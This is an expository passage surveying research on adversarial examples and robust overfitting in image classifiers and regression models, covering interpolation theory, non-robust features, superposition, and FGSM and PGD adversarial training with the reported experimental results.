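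Suppose there are n examples with d inputs each, and an attacker can move an input by up to r. The true function has smoothness β, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. For the best method that interpolates to within δ, the worst-case adversarial risk is, up to constant factors, the sum of three terms:

- **Movement of the true function, r^(2 min(1, β)).** The true value itself can change between the original input and the shifted one.
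- **Ordinary estimation error, n^(−2β/(2β+d)).** This falls as the sample grows, more slowly in higher dimensions.
- **The cost of interpolation.** Among the training examples within reach of the attacker, take the label with the largest noise, subtract δ from the size of that noise, and square the result. If the noise is smaller than δ, or if no example is within reach, the cost is zero. The term is the average of this over inputs and samples.

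The first two terms give the best rate that any method can achieve under attack, whether or not it interpolates. The third depends on δ. The largest of n normally distributed errors is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so if δ is above a suitable multiple of √(ln n), the model can avoid fitting nearly all the noise, and the third term becomes negligible. With 10,000 examples, √(2 ln n) is about 4.3 standard deviations, and a model with a δ that large barely interpolates. If δ grows more slowly than √(ln n), and the attacker can usually reach at least one training example, the adversarial risk falls more slowly than any power of the sample size.

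If δ is at most a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the damage depends on n × r^d, which is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. When this number is far below one, the third term is proportional to it. When it is around one or higher, the adversarial risk no longer approaches zero. When it is well above ln n, the risk grows like ln(n × r^d), because the attacker can choose the noisiest of many labels. A model that always predicted zero would then do better in the worst case.

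Peng and Yang call this last effect the "curse of sample size". More data lowers the ordinary estimation error, but it also puts more noisy labels within the attacker's reach, as in the circle example. The curse applies only to methods that fit the noise closely.

The test used simulated data with one input between −2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median adversarial risk for one of the true functions, with 80 training examples. The second and third rows use the same smooth curve as the first, but replace its value at each training input with one closer to the label.

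| Method | No attack | Inputs moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth local curve, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, within about 0.9 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Weighted local curve, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

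The first three methods have the same ordinary error, because changing a curve at 80 isolated points does not affect its prediction for a random new input. Under attack, the methods that fit more closely have larger errors. For another of the functions, with shifts of up to 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples cut the smooth curve's risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exactly fitted local curve's risk from 1.233 to 2.246.

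Peng and Yang's proof covers any architecture, and they conclude that changing the architecture cannot give a nearly interpolating network the best possible robustness. But the proof has the same difficulty with images as the covering-number theorem, because training examples lie far apart in high dimensions. With 50,000 examples and 784 inputs, an attacker would typically need to move every input by almost its whole range to reach even one other example. For a shift of 0.1, n × r^d is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰, so the theory would predict no measurable loss of robustness. It could apply to images only if they vary in very few effective dimensions, or if networks spread the influence of wrong labels much further than the theory requires.

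### When to stop training

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that early stopping can be enough to achieve the best possible rate under attack. They measure the smoothness s of the true function slightly differently, but the optimal rate has the same form, r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)). A sufficiently wide network trained by gradient descent with very small steps reaches this rate if training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) and s is more than half the number of inputs.

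The stopping time does not depend on the attacker's reach r, so one model can achieve the best rate with and without an attack. Hao and Zhang, by contrast, found a trade-off for ridge regression. Their setting has many weak directions and a number of dimensions that grows with the sample size, whereas Hou and colleagues keep the number of dimensions fixed and assume a smooth true function.

If training continues to the minimum-norm exact fit, the adversarial risk grows at least in proportion to ln(n × r^d) as the number of training examples within the adversary's reach increases. The same bound applies after a finite training time of n^(1+6/d). With 1,000 examples, five input dimensions and a smoothness of 3, the recommended stopping time is about 43, while the bound applies from about 4 million. The theorems do not establish how quickly robustness declines between these times.

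An ordinary wide network that fits its training data exactly may also have high error on unperturbed data when its number of inputs is fixed. To separate this problem from adversarial vulnerability, Hou and colleagues also study a modified kernel that adds a narrow spike around each training example. The exact fit with this kernel approaches the true function on unperturbed data, so the overfitting is benign, but its adversarial risk still grows without limit.

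The adversarial risk fell and then rose during training on two simulated problems and a medical dataset with ten measurements per patient. The ordinary error did the same, so these curves do not isolate the harm to robustness. A very wide network trained on ten one-dimensional points developed sharp peaks at the noisy labels. Averaging predictions over randomly shifted inputs, after discarding extreme values, removed much of the damage in one dimension but worked poorly on the medical data and the five-dimensional problem.

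The proofs rely on networks of nearly infinite width whose features stay fixed, and on a number of input variables that does not grow with the sample. Peng and Yang also ran a small test in which an ordinary network with three hidden layers predicted the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. They trained it on 300 cars and tested it on 92. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an attacker could change each input by up to a tenth of its range, the error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30 and the error under attack at epoch 20, so a developer who used ordinary validation error to decide when to stop would have trained too long to get the most robust model. The error under attack rose less sharply when the network used all the available input variables.

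## Adversarial examples that overfitting does not explain

Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that they fool models other than the one the attacker targeted. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this happens even between models with different designs and no training pictures in common, and that the models often agree on the wrong answer. Overfitting cannot readily explain these shared mistakes. Two classifiers that learn from separate collections of digits fit different chance patterns, so a change that exploits those of one classifier should rarely fool the other.

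### The linear explanation

They proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. For a linear classifier with n inputs, the most damaging change within a maximum-norm budget of ε shifts the score by

ε × (average size of a weight) × n

Each pixel can change by at most a fixed amount, but the combined effect on the model's output grows with the number of pixels. The argument holds even if every weight is correct.

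Their linear classifier of 3s and 7s, whose error rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack, fits this account. It does not rule out overfitting, because linear classifiers can also overfit by tilting their boundary. Stronger evidence is that remedies for overfitting gave little protection. The table shows errors on MNIST digits when a one-step attack could change each pixel by 0.25. The models are maxout networks, a type of piecewise linear neural network.

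| Model | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.4% |
| Trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel | 86.2% |
| Trained with random noise of up to 0.25 on each pixel | 90.4% |
| Twelve networks averaged, attack aimed at all of them | 91.1% |
| Twelve networks averaged, attack aimed at one of them | 87.9% |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 17.9% |

Averaging networks hardly helped, even though it should cancel the quirks of each one. Training with random noise hardly helped either. A penalty on the absolute size of the first layer's weights either stopped the network from fitting the training set or had no useful effect. The last figure understates the robust error because the attack was weak by current standards.

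The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of the same task learn roughly the same weights, because learning generalises, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that deep networks resemble this shared linear classifier. They made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time.

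Later measurements contradict the linearity account for deep networks, although its formula still holds for linear models. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute every piece along a straight line between two inputs. The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many pieces, usually more than a random change of the same size did. The slopes along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average, whereas near-linearity would imply a single piece or pieces with similar slopes. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, so they were more linear than ordinary ones.

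### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Transfer between models would also make sense if adversarial changes altered real patterns in the data, because any good classifier might learn those patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push that average below zero by changing every input within the budget.

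A non-robust feature can predict the label better than a robust one, as in this invented example. Each input has one bold pixel, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 1,000 faint pixels, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one faint pixel matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.2 against the label, the bold pixel keeps its sign, but the faint average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The best possible classifier for ordinary inputs uses both features, but it typically gives the faint pixels about nine times as much weight as the bold one, so the attack makes it misclassify almost every input.

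To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class on the list.
3. Change the photograph slightly, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed photograph with the target class.
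5. Train a new network from scratch on the changed photographs and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary test photographs with their true labels.

The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 for each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. The team also ran the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

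| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more surprising. Under the next-class rule, every training photograph of a dog is labelled "frog", and every training photograph of a frog is labelled "horse". If the changes only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network could learn either those quirks, which ordinary test photographs do not contain, or the visible contents, which would make it call frogs horses and score close to zero. Guessing would score 10%. The new network scored 43.7%, which means that the pattern added to make the first network classify a dog as a frog also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs. The new network learned to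 recognise frogs from that pattern, although no training photograph of a frog was labelled "frog".

The random-target result needs more caution because some of the accuracy comes from robust features, as *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed. With random targets, the visible contents have no relation to the new labels, so even a faint visible trace of the target class creates a weak link that a classifier can learn. A linear classifier limited to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the random-target set. After training on the fixed-target set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, because the visible contents in that set are strongly associated with the wrong class.

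Ilyas and colleagues also linked these patterns to transfer. They trained five network designs on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set.

### Adversarial bugs

These results show that some adversarial changes contain patterns that generalise, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples designed to contain no such pattern. Each step of the attack pushes the network under attack towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained for the same task from different starting weights, on the right one. The table compares this attack with a standard one on CIFAR-10, both limited to changes of 8/255 in the maximum norm. The last two columns give the results of repeating the relabelling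 experiment with fixed targets.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling, true labels | Accuracy after relabelling, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new attack works almost every time but rarely transfers. A network trained on its relabelled examples learns to classify by visible contents, so it labels frogs as horses, as expected under the quirk explanation. Nakkiran also gives a toy problem, telling noisy black squares from noisy white ones, in which fitting wrong labels is enough to make a network vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. In their view, fixing such bugs would still leave the vulnerability caused by features.

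Seven years later, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They first repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. Then, for each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. They compared the average prediction of these four on the original photograph and on its adversarial version, and divided the difference by the typical difference in predictions between ordinary photographs of the two classes. A ratio near 1 means that the adversarial change shifts the other networks' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, so it has altered a shared feature. A ratio near 0 means that the change barely affects the other networks, which marks it as an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to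 the attacked network.

Among successful attacks, the table counts ratios below 0.10 as bugs. It also includes a network that Crawford and colleagues trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights change slightly.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Share of bugs, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, sharpness-aware | Share of bugs, sharpness-aware |
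|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks exploit bugs when the attacker can make only tiny changes. With the usual budget of 8/255, almost all successful attacks alter shared features. Bugs still exist at that budget, since Nakkiran's attack found them in nearly every photograph. Standard attacks follow the slope of the loss, which leads to features when the budget is large enough. The shares also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.10, bugs make up 23.1% of successful attacks at the smallest budget. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

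Bugs in this sense differ slightly from overfitting to a sample. All five networks learned from the same photographs, so they might share a weakness caused by an error in that set, and the ratio would then count it as a feature. The relabelling experiment is a better test of this because its final step uses photographs that neither network trained on.

Long training seems to add weaknesses peculiar to one network. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and made adversarial examples with it along the way. The examples fooled ten other networks most often when they came from epochs 51 to 55, just after a cut in the step size, and less often when they came from the fully trained network. The same rise and fall appeared in networks trained on data with mostly robust features and in networks trained on data with mostly non-robust ones,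 which probably rules out the popular explanation that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. Gubri and colleagues suggest that late training leads into narrow dips in the loss, where what the network has learned is too specific to itself. On this evidence, early stopping limits weaknesses peculiar to one network more than it limits non-robust features.

### Features that share the same neurons

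The experiments with features do not explain how a network stores them, or why tiny changes to the input disturb them so easily. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose an explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activities. In a space of 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so 100 features must overlap, and activating one also slightly activates others.

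On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore the small disturbances they cause in one another. An attacker can make these disturbances add up. If 100 features of equal strength are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each overlaps with a typical other one by about 0.2, where 1 is a full overlap. An attacker targeting one feature can change the other 99 by 0.01 each, in the right directions, and move the target by 99 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.2. This change has a Euclidean length of only 0.1 and leaves the target feature's own input untouched.

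Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples, in turn, reduced superposition.

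The evidence from a real network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, is only indirect. It comes from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and should do so less accurately when there is more superposition. The approximations were more accurate for robustly trained networks. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

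Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could account for transfer and for the relabelling result, since an attack that works through interference still consists of features that the network uses. But nobody can yet change the superposition in a real network without changing anything else, so they cannot estimate how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of toy network, with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features planted in it. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

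The clean result depends heavily on the set-up. Elimadi made the robust features thirty times as strong as the non-robust ones, with values of up to 6.0 against 0.2. The attack's length was a tenth of the average input's, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. Features that the attack could overwhelm so easily were of little use to the network. The task was also to reconstruct the inputs, not to predict labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, rather than predictive of a label but easily disrupted. The explanation is plausible but still needs testing in a real classifier.

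### Non-robust solutions without noise

Proofs that networks with random weights are vulnerable to adversarial examples do not apply to trained networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, therefore asked which solution gradient descent reaches when every label is correct and a robust solution exists.

When training inputs have length √d in d dimensions and are nearly at right angles to one another, a robust network with one hidden layer can give each training example its own neuron, which responds only to that example. Changing the network's answer then takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of the input's length.

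Gradient descent with very small steps does not find this network. Once the network fits the data, cross-entropy training converges to solutions that satisfy the conditions for the smallest possible weights, given that every training example has a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A network whose neurons are shared by many examples can reach these scores with far smaller weights than a network with one neuron per example. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such solution is vulnerable to one particular perturbation, which points along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With m examples split fairly evenly between the classes, the perturbation's length is at most of order √(d/m).

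Suppose there are 2,500 examples in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to one another and each of length 100. The robust network can withstand any change of length up to about 25. The linear classifier with the widest possible margin has a boundary √(10,000/2,500) = 2 away from every example. By the theorem, the trained network is as vulnerable as this linear classifier, up to a constant factor.

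The same perturbation, with its sign adjusted to the class, works on every training example and on every network that training might reach, because it depends only on the training set. This proves that adversarial examples can transfer between networks even when the labels contain no noise. The theorem requires the number of training examples to be at most roughly d divided by the largest overlap between two inputs. In experiments with much larger training sets, the perturbation still changed the network's answers on almost all examples, and widening the network did not help.

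*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed the limit and extended the result to new inputs. Its data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. Once the training set has somewhat more than k examples, enough to include every cluster, a trained network of any width has a low true loss. It is also vulnerable on new examples to a perturbation that depends only on the data distribution, although a robust network exists here too.

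The network that Frei and colleagues describe has not overfitted in either sense, since its true loss and training loss are both low. Collecting more examples from the same clusters would not make it robust, because the theorem allows a training set of any size. Both theorems describe the end point of very long training in networks with one hidden layer, so they do not establish how robust these networks are earlier in training or whether deeper networks behave the same way.

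### More data, same objective

The example with bold and faint pixels shows what more data can and cannot fix. Suppose the builders train a classifier on only the faint pixels, with correct labels, and set each pixel's weight to the average of label × pixel over the training set. The attacker can again change each pixel by 0.2.

| Classifier | Training examples | True error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
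| Faint pixels | 10 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| Faint pixels | 100 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Faint pixels | 1,000 | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Faint pixels | unlimited | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| Bold pixel only | any | 10% | 10% |

With unlimited examples, the weights contain no sampling error and the generalisation gap is zero, so there is no overfitting, but the attack still works almost every time. Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes that follow normal distributions. The exact parameters of the distribution optimise the ordinary objective, and the resulting classifier's vulnerability depends only on that distribution.

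This failure can still count as over-optimisation, but here the proxy is the true loss itself, which does not measure error under attack. Replacing the bold pixel with the faint ones cuts the true error from 10% to 0.08% but raises the robust error from 10% to 99.9%. A larger sample only makes the builders more likely to end up with the vulnerable classifier.

Changing the training data, instead of adding to it, helps to some extent. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the features that a robustly trained network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a partly robust network. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network correctly classified 42.2% of photographs attacked with a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on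 adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which the filtered photographs still contained.

The same team also measured the smallest change needed to alter the features that a network shares with its copies. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this change averaged 0.013 of the pixel range. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but left the average at 0.013. Adversarial training, which includes the attack in the training objective, raised it to 0.051.

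## Overfitting in adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers alter the training pictures to raise the loss before each weight update, then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. This objective is closer to what they want than the ordinary training loss, but it is still a proxy, because it uses a finite sample in place of all possible pictures and the change found by a particular attack in place of the worst possible change. A network can overfit to either the sample or the attack.

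### A maximum inside a minimum

With n training pictures and a perturbation budget ε, adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise

robust training loss = (1/n) × sum over pictures of [max over permitted changes δ of loss(picture + δ)]

The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner maximisation is a separate problem for each image, and its solution changes whenever the weights do. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, solving it exactly is NP-hard, so developers use an attack that quickly finds a high loss.

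The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used. It computes the slope of the loss at each pixel once, then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the slopes stay the same throughout the box of permitted changes, no other change does more damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and checks the slopes each time:

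1. Start from the original picture or a random permitted change to it.
2. Compute the slopes at the current point and move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about ten times.

FGSM and PGD can find very different perturbations when the loss is curved. Suppose one pixel may change by up to 8 brightness levels, and the loss after a change of δ levels is 1 + sin(πδ/8). The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8, where the loss is 1, the same as for the original image. PGD with steps of 2 levels stops at δ = 4, where the loss reaches its maximum of 2.

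PGD is more accurate than FGSM but requires a new gradient calculation at every step, so training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that an epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs.

With either attack, the quantity that developers minimise can only understate the robust training loss. What they want to lower has three parts:

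robust true loss = attack loss on the training set + loss the attack misses + robust generalisation gap

Training acts directly on the first term only. In robust overfitting the third term grows, and in catastrophic overfitting the second term jumps.

### Robust overfitting

Large networks can usually be trained to zero error on ordinary images without much harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged training does much more harm when it is adversarial. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 and cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut. Robust training error kept falling after that, but robust test error rose and ended at 51.4%.

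The same happened on three other datasets. The table gives errors under PGD attacks, with perturbation budgets measured in the maximum norm. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Ordinary test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, then 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, then 13.4% |
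| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, then 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, then 50.5% |

In the first three rows, the ordinary test error fell slightly while the robust test error rose by 7 or 8 points, so a developer who watched only ordinary accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training. The ImageNet figures are less precise. Rice and colleagues continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and its robust error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs.

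Early stopping recovered most of the lost robustness, and it also changed how newer methods compared with plain PGD training. The reported robust error of TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a term to balance ordinary error against robust error, was 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on choosing an early checkpoint. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The best checkpoint from a plain PGD run, with the same type of network and the same attack, had a robust error of 42.3%. They conclude that early stopping alone matches virtually all the gains reported for newer algorithms over plain PGD training.

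Choosing a checkpoint by its test error introduces selection bias, but the bias was small. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, the team held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop training. The chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

No other remedy did better than early stopping by the end of training. Penalties on the weights left the ResNet-18 with an error of 53% or worse. Cutout, which hides a random square of each picture, left it at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, at 49.1%. Gentler step-size schedules only smoothed the error curve, and their best checkpoints were worse. Only adding more data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 added photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 40.2%, although the error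 varied widely from epoch to epoch.

### Why a larger network did not cure it

In ordinary training, double descent means that adding weights or epochs can carry a model past the worst of its overfitting. Rice and colleagues also found double descent in robust test error when they varied the width of their network, but long training still raised the error at every width. Doubling the usual width lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the rise during training shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0.

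At every width, the most robust checkpoint fitted the training set less closely than the final network. A wider network can represent more functions that fit the altered training images, and training apparently finds a somewhat better one. But it still has only 50,000 images from which to learn how to classify the neighbourhood of a new image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) experimented with up to 100 million training images. They found that the best way to use extra computing power was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, provided the images were of high quality.

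### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for this overfitting is a shortage of data. More and colleagues review proofs that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple problems, because the classifier must be right throughout a region around each new input. A sample large enough for low ordinary error may therefore be too small for low robust error.

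Another explanation is that the network memorises hard or noisy examples. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, found that networks overfitted when trained against a strong attacker but not when trained against a weak one. The weak attacker produced mostly low-loss examples, while the strong attacker produced examples with a wider range of losses. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that a network classified robustly at its best checkpoint but not at the end of training. The final network still classified the unaltered images correctly, which suggests that it had kept the useful features but also memorised noise that an attacker could exploit. However, Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend not to fit mislabelled examples.

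Adversarial training could also create label noise. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that for about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images, the original label no longer fits. If the same happens in training, the network is trained on some labels that a person would reject.

Some researchers instead attribute robust overfitting to sharp minima, settings of the weights where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. A solution that depends on such exact weights may also depend on the exact training sample. Several remedies for robust overfitting work by favouring flatter minima, but their success does not prove that sharp minima are the cause.

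Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) give the most detailed account in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They trace the problem to features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, appear on both cars and trucks. Recognising wheels helps to rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but it also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. While the robust training loss is high, the benefit outweighs this drawback. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof.

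To measure this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, averaged the contributions within each class, and added up the positive similarities between classes. A higher total means more use of shared features.

| Stage of training | Use of shared features | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6 | 47.8% |
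| Final epoch | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The pattern also appeared on other datasets and in a transformer. This account fits the success of distillation, in which a teacher network supplies softer labels, such as a small probability of "truck" for a car. Training on these labels penalises a network less for using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. Both its use of shared features and its robust accuracy declined much less by the end of training.

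These measurements are correlations, and the accompanying theorem describes a slightly different failure. In a simplified problem with three classes, Wei and colleagues prove that adversarial training drops the shared features entirely once the budget passes a threshold, although keeping them would raise robust accuracy. The theorem averages the loss over the whole distribution, so the surrogate loss causes this failure even with unlimited data.

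### Twenty million generated images

An experiment in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) helps to distinguish between these explanations, although its main purpose was to raise accuracy. The researchers mixed labelled images from an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator, into adversarial training without increasing the number of training steps. The diffusion model had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the checkpoint with the best validation result and after 400 epochs.

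| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting shrank steadily as the number of generated images grew, and disappeared by 500,000. In separate runs with 20 million generated images, early stopping made almost no difference even when training lasted 2,400 epochs, with an accuracy of 67.3% at both the best and final checkpoints. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs made the best checkpoint worse.

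A shortage of data is therefore the best-supported explanation. However, the generator had seen only the original 50,000 photographs, so the network lacked distinct training points but not necessarily new information about the classes. The points also had to be realistic. A million crude images made in 5 sampling steps gave an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 63.4% for images made in 20 steps.

Repeated exposure to a few hard or mislabelled photographs is evidently not enough to cause robust overfitting, which contradicts a simple version of the memorisation account. In the 2,400-epoch run, original photographs made up a fifth of each batch, so the network trained on each one about 480 times. In the 400-epoch run without generated images, it trained on each one 400 times and lost almost 10 points after its best checkpoint. The generated images may prevent memorisation by taking up the network's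 capacity, since its accuracy on the training set fell as their number increased.

The experiment is weaker evidence about sharp minima, because nobody measured how flat the solutions were. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights over recent training steps, which tends to favour flatter solutions, but the runs without generated images still overfitted badly. The results fit Wei and colleagues' account of training, since a large dataset would keep the training loss too high for the network to start discarding shared features such as wheels. Their theorem alone does not explain the results, because more data of the same kind would not change its conclusion.

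### When a robust fit does little harm

A network can fit wrong labels and resist every attack on its training examples without robust overfitting. An invented linear problem shows this. Each input has one signal coordinate, which is +10 for one class and −10 for the other, and 10,000 noise coordinates with variance 1. Ten of the 100 training examples have the wrong label. Training produces the linear classifier that maximises the distance between the boundary and the closest training example.

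An attacker with a Euclidean budget ε can move every example ε closer to the boundary. Reducing every distance by the same amount does not change which classifier has the widest margin, so adversarial training has the same solution as ordinary training here, as long as ε is smaller than that margin. The solution gives some weight to the signal and uses the noise coordinates to fit each training example separately. Every training example, including the mislabelled ones, is about 12 from the boundary, so the robust training error is zero for every budget in the table. The robust errors are calculated for new inputs with correct labels, assuming that the noise in different examples is exactly orthogonal.

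| Budget | Robust error, all training labels correct | Robust error, ten labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 0.06% |
| 3 | below 0.001% | 2% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 57% |

With a budget of 2, the overfitting is benign even by the robust measure. With a budget of 5, the same classifier does worse than guessing, although a classifier that used only the signal would make no mistakes. The weights that fit the wrong labels nearly cancel on a new input, as in the earlier example with 10,000 useless inputs, and an attacker with a small budget can recover only part of their combined effect.

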